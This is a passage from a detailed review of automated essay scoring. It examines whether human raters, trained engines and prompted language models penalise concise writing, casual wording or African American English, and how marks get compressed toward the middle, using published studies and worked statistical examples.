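Whether that disadvantage counts as bias depends on what the test is meant to measure. One view is that length is a reasonable sign of quality, because writers need a certain number of words to support a claim with examples and answer an objection, and because fluency is itself a skill, especially in a foreign language. The other is that raters are simply impressed by quantity. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tested both views with a correlational study and an experiment.

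The correlational study used 2,389 essays written in English by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. The essays averaged 311 words, and trained ETS raters scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening results, and confidence in writing English into one measure of proficiency.

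Proficiency correlated with length at only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability together explained 38 percent of the variation in scores. Adding length raised this to 62 percent. Fleckenstein and colleagues think this could be a sign of bias, since length mattered so much beyond proficiency. But their measure of proficiency included no writing test. A student can read and listen well and still struggle to build an argument, and students who can build one will usually write more. The extra 24 percentage points could reflect writing skill, rater bias or some of each.

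The experiment separated essay length from expert score. From the essays on which both ETS raters had agreed, the researchers picked 45, five for each combination of three expert scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths. Then 84 trainee teachers each rated nine essays, one per combination, on the same rubric. The trainees gave the longer essays lower marks, the opposite of what a preference for length would produce.

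| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

If the expert scores are right, the pattern in these averages means the trainees were too hard on long, weak essays, perhaps because they were counting mistakes and a long essay has room for more. But if the experts gave extra credit for length, a short essay they scored 2 would be better than a long essay they scored 2, and trainees who ignored length would produce the same pattern.

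Fleckenstein and colleagues prefer the first reading because they find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters. But this is not so implausible, since they cite two comparisons in which scores followed length slightly more closely among experienced raters than among novices. The experiment also had only five essays per combination, so a few unusual essays could have affected the result.

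In the pool from which those essays came, only 22 of the 350 eligible essays with an expert score of 4 fell in the shortest third, compared with 218 in the longest. This is another problem for concise writers, because an engine trained on such a pool has very few examples of short essays that deserve a high mark.

### Time limits

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman attributes the link between length and score to the format of the test. He compared College Board research, a 2010 study and his own writing tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores on essays written in 25 minutes, about 20 percent when writers had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. For a set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for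 1.7 percent.

He argues that students who must write at once on a topic they have hardly considered differ mainly in how much they can produce. Given time or prior knowledge, they differ in other ways. He concludes that scoring engines match human scores largely by counting words, and that this works only because the tests are artificial.

The trend fits his argument, but the comparisons differ in students and tasks as well as time, and longer assignments often come with a word limit. A limit alone weakens the correlation between length and score, because everyone writes about the same amount. Suppose length explains 49 percent of the variation in scores when students can write as much as they like. If a limit cuts the spread of lengths to a third, that share falls to about 10 percent, even though each extra word still goes with the same gain in score.

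People who defend length as a sign of skill can accept Perelman's figures. Madnani and colleagues count fluency as part of writing proficiency, and Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that raters may reasonably use length as a sign of it on a timed task. On that view, the link between length and scores should weaken when students have more time, because speed matters less. The disagreement is over whether a test should measure how quickly someone can write about an unfamiliar topic. Perelman thinks it shouldn't, because nobody has to do this outside a test.

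A weight for length learned from 30-minute essays is a poor basis for scoring other kinds of writing. Fleckenstein and colleagues give the example of emails, which readers expect to be short. An engine trained on timed essays would still reward length when used on emails or take-home work, and even people who defend rewarding length would find that hard to justify.

### Engines trained on human scores

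Some feature-based engines have measured length through features with other names. According to Perelman, version 2.0 of ETS's e-rater engine scored "organization" by counting elements such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and "development" by the average number of words in each element. Multiplying the two gives roughly the total word count, and he cites two ETS researchers who found in 2008 that word count could replace both.

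*Beyond Essay Length* (2004), an ETS study of TOEFL essays, found that e-rater99, a version of e-rater, explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length already predicted. Its successor, e-rater01, did significantly better. But a model that uses other information can still give weight to length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence from the main American national assessment that standard e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did.

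Neural networks can pick up essay length even though they have no feature called "development". *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) showed how with a small change to a simple network. Many networks of that period produced a list of numbers for each word in an essay and then averaged the lists, which divides out the essay's length. Jeon and Strube instead divided the sum of the lists by the average length of all essays on the same prompt. Short essays then produced smaller totals, so the network had information about length.

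On the 2012 ASAP essays, this raised agreement with human scores from a QWK of 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as much more complex networks achieved. It made almost no difference on TOEFL essays, where length and score correlate less strongly (0.59 on average, compared with 0.70 for ASAP). Jeon and Strube suggest that other networks' good results on ASAP may also have depended on length.

The results for individual prompts make this less convincing. About 70 percent of the average gain came from one of the eight ASAP prompts, where length correlated less with scores than on the others. The change also didn't improve a version built on XLNet, a pretrained language model, so XLNet either didn't need the information or already captured it.

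Jeon and Strube also added a measure of content, which compares an essay's words with those in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays. Combined with XLNet, this measure gave their best result on both collections. It may still depend on length, however, because a short essay contains fewer different words and so tends to look less like any large group of essays. Other developers limit length directly. In *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), for example, a language model summarizes essays to at most 512 tokens before scoring.

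### Prompted models

Prompted models don't learn from a program's human scores, so they have no direct way to pick up its raters' habits. In April 2026, Kucia and colleagues published the broadest comparison of length effects in these models. They ran five open models on three essay collections. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score for each essay. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, with separate scores for six traits such as grammar and cohesion. DREsS has 8,487 essays by learners of English as a foreign language, with scores for three traits. For the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, Kucia's team compared the correlation between length and score with the same correlation for human raters.

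*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) repeated the comparison in November on 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays, using 18 newer open models.

| Study and essays | Length and human score | Length and model score |
|---|---|---|
| Kucia and colleagues, ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Rangel and Davalos, ASAP 2.0 sample | 0.73 | 0.42 (median model) |
| Kucia and colleagues, DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Kucia and colleagues, ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

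On ASAP 2.0, the models' scores correlated with essay length much less than human scores did. Kucia and colleagues take this to mean that Llama kept to the rubric and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. That is possible, but a less accurate marker's scores will correlate less with everything, including length.

Rangel and Davalos also found that the median model scored the shortest fifth of essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points higher than human raters did, and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points lower. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* found the same pattern for much smaller models in 11 of 12 set-ups. With one of these models, the pattern nearly disappeared when the researchers asked for a separate mark on each trait and rescaled the results.

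Much of this apparent favouritism toward short essays comes from the models rarely giving scores near the ends of the scale. Essays that raters scored 1 averaged 2.15 from the models, and essays that raters scored 6 averaged 4.00. Short essays mostly have low human scores, so a model that keeps its scores near the middle will over-score them regardless of how it treats length.

A fairer comparison holds the human score fixed. Putting Rangel and Davalos's median correlations into the partial correlation formula gives only about 0.06 between model score and length, so the typical model gave short and long essays nearly the same marks when raters had scored them alike. The figure is rough because it combines medians from 18 models, but it is evidence against a large penalty for brevity in these models. The study's length analysis doesn't cover its four proprietary models, which scored only 50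 essays.

On the learner essays in ELLIPSE, by contrast, Llama's marks followed length more closely than human scores did, so the longer of two essays with the same human score must have tended to get the higher mark from Llama. The figures for DREsS, also learner essays, imply the same. Llama may be penalizing brevity, or the pattern may come from rater noise, because a single human score measures skill imperfectly and length may reflect some of the skill that the score misses.

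A model's biases can also change with the task. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked general chat models to choose between an answer and a padded version of it that added no facts. At least three models tended to prefer the padded version. An essay scorer usually marks one response against a rubric instead of comparing two, so this result doesn't establish that models favor padding when they score essays.

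### Harsh marks and sample size

Kucia and colleagues found that strictness was a bigger problem than length. Given a short prompt that only named the traits, Llama scored grammar on ELLIPSE an average of 1.04 points lower than human raters did on a 5-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The researchers suggest that human raters forgive errors when the meaning is clear, and that a model with no information about the writer may apply a native speaker's standard.

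They also asked how many human-scored essays a school would need to detect such a bias. Starting with five essays, they computed a 95 percent confidence interval for the average error and added five more at a time until the interval excluded zero. On ELLIPSE, the median across models, traits and prompts was five essays. On ASAP 2.0, the median was ten, but one combination needed 1,460.

The range is so wide because the number depends on the size of the bias. As a rule of thumb,

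essays needed ≈ (1.96 × spread of errors / bias)²

If errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, a bias of 1 point takes two or three essays to detect, while a bias of 0.05 takes almost a thousand. The smallest published figures are probably optimistic, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first positive result makes a false alarm more likely.

These numbers are for a bias that affects everyone, but a penalty on concise writers is a difference between two groups, which is harder to detect. With the same spread of errors, a school would need about 250 concise writers and 250 comparable others for an 80 percent chance of detecting a penalty of 0.2 points. A check on a few dozen essays could show that an engine scores essays too low overall but miss an additional penalty on concise writers.

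### Changing the length but not the content

Altering a response and scoring it again can separate the effect of length from that of content, which correlations can't fully do. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports that Ravindran and Choi did this in 2025 with a scoring engine based on a transformer, the type of neural network that includes BERT. Pasting in a second copy of each response raised the average score by 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. This is strong evidence that the engine rewarded length itself, because the copy added no new content.

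Walsh and Ivan got a different result with a newer kind of scoring engine, which gives short answers about workplace and classroom situations a score from 1 to 5. GPT-5 models check each answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression then weights the results. Walsh and Ivan, who both work for the company that runs the test, altered 545 answers by 318 students in four ways.

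| Added to each answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77 percent longer but barely changed the average score. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score. Only adding the stock phrase raised it, and that phrase is relevant to the skills on the test.

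An engine that ignores padding around a clear point could still score a concise answer too low, because it may fail to recognize the same point in fewer words. To test for this, researchers have to shorten answers without removing anything that matters.

In another experiment, Walsh and Ivan studied vocabulary and sentence structure by having GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at different reading levels while keeping the meaning. One set of rewrites averaged 48.2 words, about 11 percent shorter than the originals, and scored 3.10, compared with 3.11 for the originals. The simplest rewrites averaged 42.3 words and scored 2.89. That drop might come from length, plainer words or details lost in rewriting, and no human rater scored the rewrites to check. For this engine, modest shortening seems to have little effect on scores, but the effect of heavier cuts is unclear.

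### Where the claim about concise writers comes from

The claim that scoring engines penalize concise students is repeated more often than the evidence justifies. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues give it only as a hypothetical example. Madnani and colleagues, whom they cite, write that a scoring model relying mainly on length "will not generate fair scores", but they didn't compare concise students with others of equal skill.

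Madnani and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2014 article by Perelman, for the link between length and score. That link holds across essays in general and would exist even if every engine treated concise writers fairly.

There are still good reasons to take the claim seriously. When an engine measures quality imperfectly, regression gives weight to length, and Ravindran and Choi's result suggests that at least one engine raised scores substantially for repeated text. The risk is probably greatest for engines trained on human scores of timed essays. For prompted models, the ASAP 2.0 figures and Walsh and Ivan's experiments suggest a small effect or none, though the results for learner essays do not rule one out.

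Existing datasets with several responses from each student would allow a direct test. Each student in Fleckenstein and colleagues' project answered four essay prompts, and ETS supplied both human and e-rater scores. Walsh and Ivan built their engine on 26,571 responses from 910 students, about 29 each.

### When brevity should cost marks

A student might argue in 240 words that cities should limit cars, supporting the position with two facts from the source text and answering an obvious objection. If the rubric rewards only reasoning and evidence, this essay should get the same mark as a 400-word essay that does the same things. If raters prefer longer essays, an engine can match their scores perfectly and still under-mark this student.

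Adjusting an engine to match raters can create exactly this problem. Rangel and Davalos found that length alone, fitted to 100 human-scored essays, agreed with raters better (QWK 0.688) than any of their 18 open models did without adjustment (0.604 at best). Combining length with the average mark of the three best models raised agreement to 0.758, about the level of two human raters. In one of their fitted formulas,

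score before rounding = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model mark + 1.39 × ln(words)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the models give both car essays a 3. The 400-word essay comes out 0.71 points higher, and with the cut-points from the same fit, it gets a 3 and the 240-word essay gets a 2. Rangel and Davalos warn that this kind of adjustment can reward verbosity and advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions.

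Another student also writes 240 words but only says that cars are bad for health and cities would be nicer without them. This essay is short because its argument is undeveloped, and it should get a lower mark than a longer essay with real support. Forcing an engine to give short and long essays the same average mark would over-score this student. Word count can't distinguish this essay from the complete one, so raters would have to judge completeness separately, preferably by checking off specific claims and pieces of evidence to reduce the influence of their overall impression of length.

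Length should matter least in short factual answers, because a rubric usually lists what an answer must contain. "Carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place on haemoglobin, so muscles get less oxygen" makes its points in a dozen words, and a second paragraph repeating them should earn no extra marks. Scoring each rubric point separately helps, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. Longer answers are more likely to contain any given point, so a classifier trained on human marks can still learn to use length as evidence that the point is there.

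*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested prompted models on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six model configurations wrote answers, and the same six graded them against rubrics taken from the published exam materials. Within a question, longer answers got higher marks, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. However, the three configurations that averaged about 230 characters per answer earned 0.875 of the maximum marks, while the three that averaged about 520 earned 0.868. Lin concludes that longer answers to a question got higher marks because they covered more of the rubric, and that a terse style did not lower marks.

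This is encouraging, but no human marked the answers, so nobody knows whether the two sets were equally good. If the terse answers were actually better, equal marks would hide a penalty for terseness. Capable language models wrote the answers, and their short answers tend to be complete. A student's short answer may leave a step implied or use a phrase that the rubric's author didn't expect, so a grader has to decide whether it makes the point.

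## Informal or unpolished wording and its link to economic status

"Kids should get a say in the rules" and "Students deserve a voice in school policy" make the same point, but the second sounds more like school writing. That difference may deserve some credit on a writing exam but none in a science answer.

Scoring engines can favor polished wording in several ways. A feature-based engine might count slang as misspelling, or give credit for long clauses and rare words. A fine-tuned model can learn any preference its human raters had for formal language. A prompted model has learned from published prose and may treat casual wording as a sign of weak thinking.

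As with length, researchers can isolate the effect of wording by altering a response and scoring it again, this time changing its style but keeping its content the same:

effect of wording = score of the original − score of the rewrite

This works only if the rewrite preserves the ideas, which is hard because a casual version of an essay can easily lose a qualification or a link between two claims.

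### Casual and non-native wording in prompted models

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) used this method on two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in casual language and in the style of a non-native speaker. One casual solution to an equation includes the words "and boom x = 4".

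Each model marked all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt asked it to judge content and included the instruction "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style," but both models still took marks off the rewritten essays.

| Change to the essay | Average points lost, Llama | Average points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
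| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for casual essays varied little from essay to essay. The reported effect size implies that the losses had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so most of the 20 essays must have lost about two points.

Mathematics and programming answers lost few points. Only one of the twelve comparisons in those subjects was statistically significant. In that comparison, Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Chance alone would produce at least one significant result in twelve comparisons nearly half the time.

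Jadhav and colleagues conclude that models grade fairly when an answer is objectively right or wrong. But they started from correct answers, and both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers however they were worded. This is weak evidence about how models grade a partly correct explanation in casual language, where the grader has to work out what the student meant.

The essay result has limits too. The researchers wrote the essays themselves and applied each style throughout, while real students are usually less consistent. They also supplied the human scores, one per question, and no person scored the rewritten versions. A careful teacher with the same instructions might also have taken off a point if the argument in the casual version was less precise. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

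Style may also reasonably count toward an essay mark. A grader can check that x equals 4 without paying attention to the prose, but the clarity and force of an argument depend partly on its wording. If a rubric covers language, taking off a point for slang might be correct. But these models were instructed to ignore style, so their deductions for it were still errors. A teacher who wants marks for ideas alone can't rely on such an instruction to get them. The instruction may still have helped, but the researchers didn't run the prompt without it, so the size of any effect is unknown.

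### Splitting the gap between richer and poorer students

A penalty for unpolished wording lowers poorer students' marks more than richer students' only if the two groups write differently. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, estimated how much of the gap in essay marks between the two groups comes from wording. They used the 20,759 PERSUADE 2.0 essays with a record of whether the student was economically disadvantaged. On a 1-to-6 scale, human raters gave richer students an average of 3.65 and poorer students 2.98, a gap of 0.67 points.

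Richer students wrote longer essays than poorer students and used about 50% more of the abstract nouns typical of academic prose, such as "participation" (13.4 per essay, compared with 8.9). The extra length explains only part of the difference in abstract nouns.

To separate ideas from wording, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite every essay at six levels of writing quality, from error-filled to highly skilled, without changing the argument. They call the resulting set of roughly 125,000 rewrites a generated panel. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers discarded those it flagged for altered content, at most 4 percent of the rewrites at any level.

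The researchers scored the rewrites with two statistical models instead of human markers. Both models were effectively automated scoring engines, trained to predict human marks, one on richer students' essays and the other on poorer students'. Each combined 355 measures of style with a numerical summary of the essay's meaning from BERT, and explained about three-quarters of the variation in human marks on the original essays.

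The method assumes separability, meaning that a mark is a sum of two parts:

score = content + style

Polish is then worth the same number of points whether the argument is strong or weak. With that assumption, the gap between the groups splits into three terms:

gap = (C_richer − C_poorer) + (W_richer − W_poorer) + T

Here C is a group's average for content and W is its average for wording, both according to the model trained on richer students' essays. T, the difference in scoring standards, is how much higher that model scores poorer students' essays than the other model does.

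The rewrites let us estimate C and W. Every essay now exists in the same six styles, so a difference between the groups' average scores on the rewrites must come from content, and this difference is C. To estimate W, we take the average amount by which richer students' original essays outscore their rewrites and subtract the same figure for poorer students. For example, if richer students' essays average 3.6 as written and 3.5 when rewritten, and poorer students' average 3.0 and 3.1, then C is 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 and W is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. Together they equal the full difference of 0.6 between the groups' original scores.

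The actual results were as follows.

| Source of the gap | Points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.456 | 69% |
| Style | 0.173 | 26% |
| Different scoring standards | 0.034 | 5% |

So most of the gap remains when everyone's ideas appear in the same styles. Style accounted for 19 to 28 percent of the gap, depending on which rewrites the researchers used. They say this split describes where the gap lies in these essays and does not predict what would happen if schools taught poorer students to write more formally.

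### How far to trust the split

Kunievsky and Pertusi tested separability by checking whether a change of style moved both groups' scores equally. Changing the style level shifted scores by a few tenths of a point to well over a point, and the difference between the shifts for richer and poorer students was only about a tenth as large. This supports the assumption for the two models, but human raters might give polish more credit when the essay has a real argument.

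Part of the analysis does not require separability. If GPT-4o rewrote every essay in its default style, about three-quarters of the gap would remain, as measured by the same scoring models. This suggests that writing assistants would narrow the gap but not close it.

The split also depends on GPT-4o not changing the content, and GPT-4o both produced the rewrites and checked them. In one published example, a student notes that some people want teachers to design summer projects so that students can keep learning. In the most polished rewrite, teachers provide "a structured opportunity for summer learning", although the student had not mentioned structure. If polished rewrites tend to improve arguments slightly, the method will count some content as style.

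Other errors have the opposite effect and overstate how much of the gap comes from content. Any difference that remains after rewriting counts as content, which probably includes much of the difference in length. The scoring models also used students' characteristics as inputs. Rewriting doesn't change these, so any effect they have on scores counts as content too. That effect is unlikely to explain the main result, because content accounts for 67 to 71 percent of the gap within each group (white students, non-white students, boys and girls).

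The 5 percent for scoring standards may not reflect the raters at all, although it looks most like bias because it compares different marks for the same text. An imperfect model's predictions shift toward the average mark of the essays it was trained on, and that average was lower for poorer students. Two models trained on marks from a single even-handed rater could show the same small difference.

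In their introduction, Kunievsky and Pertusi write that the style share rises from around 25 percent in grade 6 to over 40 percent in grade 11. Their detailed results give 29.6 percent (standard error 6 points) for grade 6 and 42.2 percent for grade 11. They suggest that older students' styles diverge more, or that raters of older students care more about style.

The type of task may matter as much as age. The grade 6 estimates are identical to those for a single prompt, about a cowboy's sea voyages, so grade 6 students apparently answered only that prompt. The style share was highest on prompts without a source text, such as distance learning (45 percent) and summer projects (41 percent). Without a source text, raters have less of a shared idea of what a complete answer contains, so presentation may count for more. If older students answered more of these prompts, the style share would rise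 with grade even if nothing about the students or raters changed.

### What an engine would copy

An engine trained on these marks would learn to reward style as well as content. By the study's estimate, poorer students would score an average of 0.17 points lower because of wording alone. On a whole-number scale, that is equivalent to about one in six of their essays losing a point.

A standard audit wouldn't detect this, because it compares the engine's scores with the same human marks. The PERSUADE raters used a rubric that covers language, so some credit for polish was legitimate. That credit becomes bias if a school uses the same engine to judge how well students reason, or to mark history and science answers.

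An engine could also rely on style more than raters do. Students with better ideas tend to express them better, so an engine can predict marks well from style without judging the ideas separately, even if raters judged both. In Kunievsky and Pertusi's data, style measures alone explained 71 percent of the variation in poorer students' marks and 75 percent in richer students'. Adding BERT's summary of the meaning raised these figures by only one or two percentage points.

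Polish is a less reliable sign of good thinking among poorer students. The correlation between the content and style components was 0.38 among richer students and 0.19 among poorer ones. Poorer students were therefore more likely than the overall correlation suggests to write strong ideas in plain or error-filled prose, or thin ideas in smooth prose. An engine that scores polish as evidence of good thinking will misjudge both kinds of writer. The researchers didn't test a scoring engine for this problem, and the two correlations depend on the same assumptions as the rest of their analysis.

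### African American English

Dialect is a harder case than slang because it has its own grammar. In African American English, "she be busy" means she is usually busy, while "she busy" means she is busy now. A rater who doesn't know this rule, or an engine that doesn't account for it, will count both as mistakes.

In *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) found evidence that human raters penalize African American English. They took three old essays from a writing test that Georgia's public university students had to pass and corrected the surface errors. They then made three versions of each by inserting eight features typical of African American English, eight errors typical of people learning English, or eight errors typical of standard English writers, such as misspellings. The test's administrator mixed these nine essays with real ones from a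 live exam, and the raters, who didn't know about the study, produced 358 usable ratings.

On the middling essay, the odds of failing were 6.1 times as high for the African American English version as for the standard version, and 7.6 times as high as for the learner version. On the best essay, the ratios were 9.1 and 4.2. The researchers describe these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, which overstates the effect. If 20 percent of raters failed the standard version, an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean that about 60 percent failed the African American English version, three times as many.

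The inserted features may also have differed in seriousness. A missing verb can bother a reader more than a misplaced comma, whoever wrote the essay. Johnson and VanBrackle acknowledge this but think the more likely cause is the overall pattern, which suggested a particular kind of writer. With only three essays, the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but a scoring engine trained on marks like these could learn the penalty.

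Few studies have tested scoring engines directly. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 real answers from an online mathematics platform. The answers came from schools with many Black students, and each contained one of four grammatical features common in African American English. A researcher replaced the feature with its standard form, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 0.02 points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. The confidence interval extended to a penalty of 0.13 points, so the result is evidence against a large effect from a single feature.

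This comparison is weaker evidence about the dialect as a whole because most of the "standard" versions still contained other dialect features or spelling mistakes. GPT-4o was therefore comparing unpolished answers with slightly more polished ones. At least one correction also reversed the student's meaning, changing a statement that nobody can pay more than $12 into one that anyone can.

When Siedahmed and colleagues described the dialect in the prompt and told GPT-4o not to penalize it, marks rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the corrected versions. They see this as a sign that prompts can reduce bias, but their new prompt also dropped the requirement that a top-scoring answer include a complete explanation, and an easier rubric would raise everyone's marks.

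Dialect bias may affect essay scores more than mathematics scores. Siedahmed and colleagues describe experiments by their co-author Jaclyn Ocumpaugh in which GPT-4 marked essays with and without features of the dialect. They report that GPT-4 was slightly less biased than human raters, and that telling it to accept the dialect reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Studies of other kinds of text also give reason for concern. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models, which score chatbots' replies during training, and found that they generally preferred replies in mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated each tweet's author on a range of traits. They gave lower scores on positive traits when the tweet was in African American English than when it was in a standard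 English version with the same meaning. Neither study involved student work, and rating a tweet's author is very different from marking an answer against a rubric.

An engine that checks only for particular ideas should be less sensitive to dialect. Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, tested one called PyrEval on eighth graders' essays about roller coasters. PyrEval turns each sentence into numbers, compares it with model sentences for six physics ideas, and gives credit if the similarity reaches 0.5. Of 307 essays, 122 contained nonstandard features, including ones typical of African American English, though many of the features were as minor as a missing apostrophe. In 105 of the 122 essays, PyrEval's results matched the researchers' for every sentence that contained both a nonstandard feature and one of the six ideas.

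Kim and colleagues examined the other 17 essays and attributed none of the disagreements to nonstandard grammar. They cited causes such as long sentences and other sentences that expressed the same idea. However, they didn't test the effect of grammar by rewriting the essays in standard English and running PyrEval again. One student lost credit for a sentence beginning "The law conservation of energy states", which scored 0.49, and the missing "of" could have made the difference.

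## Errors that depend on how good the answer is

A scoring engine can make different average errors for two groups even if it doesn't penalize brevity, casual wording, dialect or any other writing habit that distinguishes them. This happens when its errors vary with the quality of the answer and one group's answers are better on average.

### A pull toward the middle

Suppose an engine moves every mark 20 percent of the way toward an overall average of 3.5:

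S = H + 0.2 × (3.5 − H)

Group A has four students, with human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Group B has four, with scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Human score | Engine score | Error | Groups with a student at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | A |
| 2 | 2.3 | +0.3 | A |
| 3 | 3.1 | +0.1 | A and B |
| 4 | 3.9 | −0.1 | A and B |
| 5 | 4.7 | −0.3 | B |
| 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | B |

The engine over-scores group A by an average of 0.2 points (2.7 instead of 2.5) and under-scores group B by the same amount (4.3 instead of 4.5), although its formula doesn't use group membership.

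This engine is flagged on the overall score difference, which shows how well group membership predicts the error. The value is 0.44 because membership explains 44 percent of the variation in error. If the auditor divides by the standard deviation of all eight human scores, the SMDs are +0.13 and −0.13, both outside the usual limit of 0.10. But the CSD is zero because the human score fully determines the error, so adding the group to the regression improves nothing. For example, a student with a human score of 3 gets a 3.1 from the engine in either group.

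This isn't group-level bias, since comparable students get the same mark, but it can still do harm. If a school offers extra teaching to everyone with an unrounded mark of 2 or below, two students from group A qualify on human scores but only one on the engine's. The other misses out on help because the engine scored them too high. If the school also gives a prize for marks of 5 or above, two students from group B win on human scores but only one on the engine's.

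This school could correct both decisions by reversing the formula, because it pulls everyone's marks in the same way. Real scoring engines also make random errors, and stretching their marks to undo the pull would enlarge those errors too.

Engines trained on human scores tend to pull scores toward the average, because a guess near the average is safest when the text doesn't clearly indicate the score. In Johnson and McCaffrey's formula for engines that use linear regression, the pull is 1 − r², where r is the correlation with the true scores, so a pull of 20 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.89. *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring* (Schaller, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that engines trained on essays by German secondary students in one range of ability were very inaccurate for students outside it.

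### Compressed marks from chat models

Prompted models don't learn from a program's human scores to avoid extreme marks, but their marks bunch together too. For the open models that Rangel and Davalos tested, the gap between the marks given to the lowest-rated and highest-rated essays was, on average, only 37 percent of the gap between the human raters' scores. GPT-4o tends not to give top marks, which fits the same pattern.

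OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report that the University of Cambridge (2026) publicized in May, measured this on 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. The researchers compared marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with those the essays had received from human examiners in normal marking, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, every model gave an essay several points less than the human mark if that mark was 75, and several points more if it was 50. Human and model marks matched in the upper 50s to low 60s, near the middle of each university's distribution. The spread of a model's marks was between 47 and 82 percent of the human spread, depending on the model and university.

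The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model. Some described the expected distribution of marks, and some also told the model to correct its bias. Even the best prompts left the marks compressed. Combining the three models' marks didn't help, because all three made the same kind of error.

Random rater error would produce part of this compression even if the engine were perfect, because an essay marked 75 is more likely to deserve a little less than a little more. If the average is 62 and two markers' scores correlate at 0.7, then essays marked 75 deserve, on average, about

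62 + 0.7 × (75 − 62) = 71

A perfect engine would therefore appear to under-score them by four points, and its marks would have only √0.7, or 84 percent, of the spread of the human marks. Inconsistent markers could explain nearly all of the mildest compression that OpRaise found, but to produce the 47 percent figure, their marks would have to correlate at only 0.22.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, report a stronger effect. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. According to their statistical model, an essay that a human marked at 50 would get about 16 points more from the chat models, and one marked at 80 would get about 13 points less, leaving the two about one point apart. If markers correlate at 0.7, their inconsistency would explain about a third of each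 gap. The predictions are rough because very few essays had marks near either extreme and only one academic marked each essay.

The models' marks were still compressed when the models were shown some human marks, with or without the marker's comments. Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric causes this. Many rubrics separate the top bands with words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers have learned to apply and a chat model may not distinguish.

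Overall leniency, a separate fault, was much less stable in this study. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 points below the human markers when it had only the essay and the rubric. When it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, it averaged 7.3 points above them. Kay and colleagues found no clear explanation. A school that used the leniency measured in one set-up to correct marks from the other would make those marks worse.

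A lenient engine tends to raise the marks of weaker groups more than those of stronger ones, even when it adds the same amount to every mark that has room to rise. Stronger groups have more answers at or near the top of the scale, where marks can rise little or not at all. Without a top mark, adding the same amount to every answer would leave the gap between groups unchanged.

The University of Cambridge suggests that large differences between human and model marks could flag essays for another human to review. But if compression means the model rarely gives very high or very low marks, many of the flagged essays will be excellent or very poor ones that the first marker judged correctly.

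### Partly correct answers

An engine can also be less accurate at some levels of quality than at others, without consistently scoring too high or too low. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested for this with 152 students' answers to each of their two biology questions, one about smoking and the other about anemia. An expert in biology education decided which of ten required ideas each answer contained, so the human score ran from 0 to 10. The researchers then counted how many of the ten yes-or-no decisions another marker made differently:

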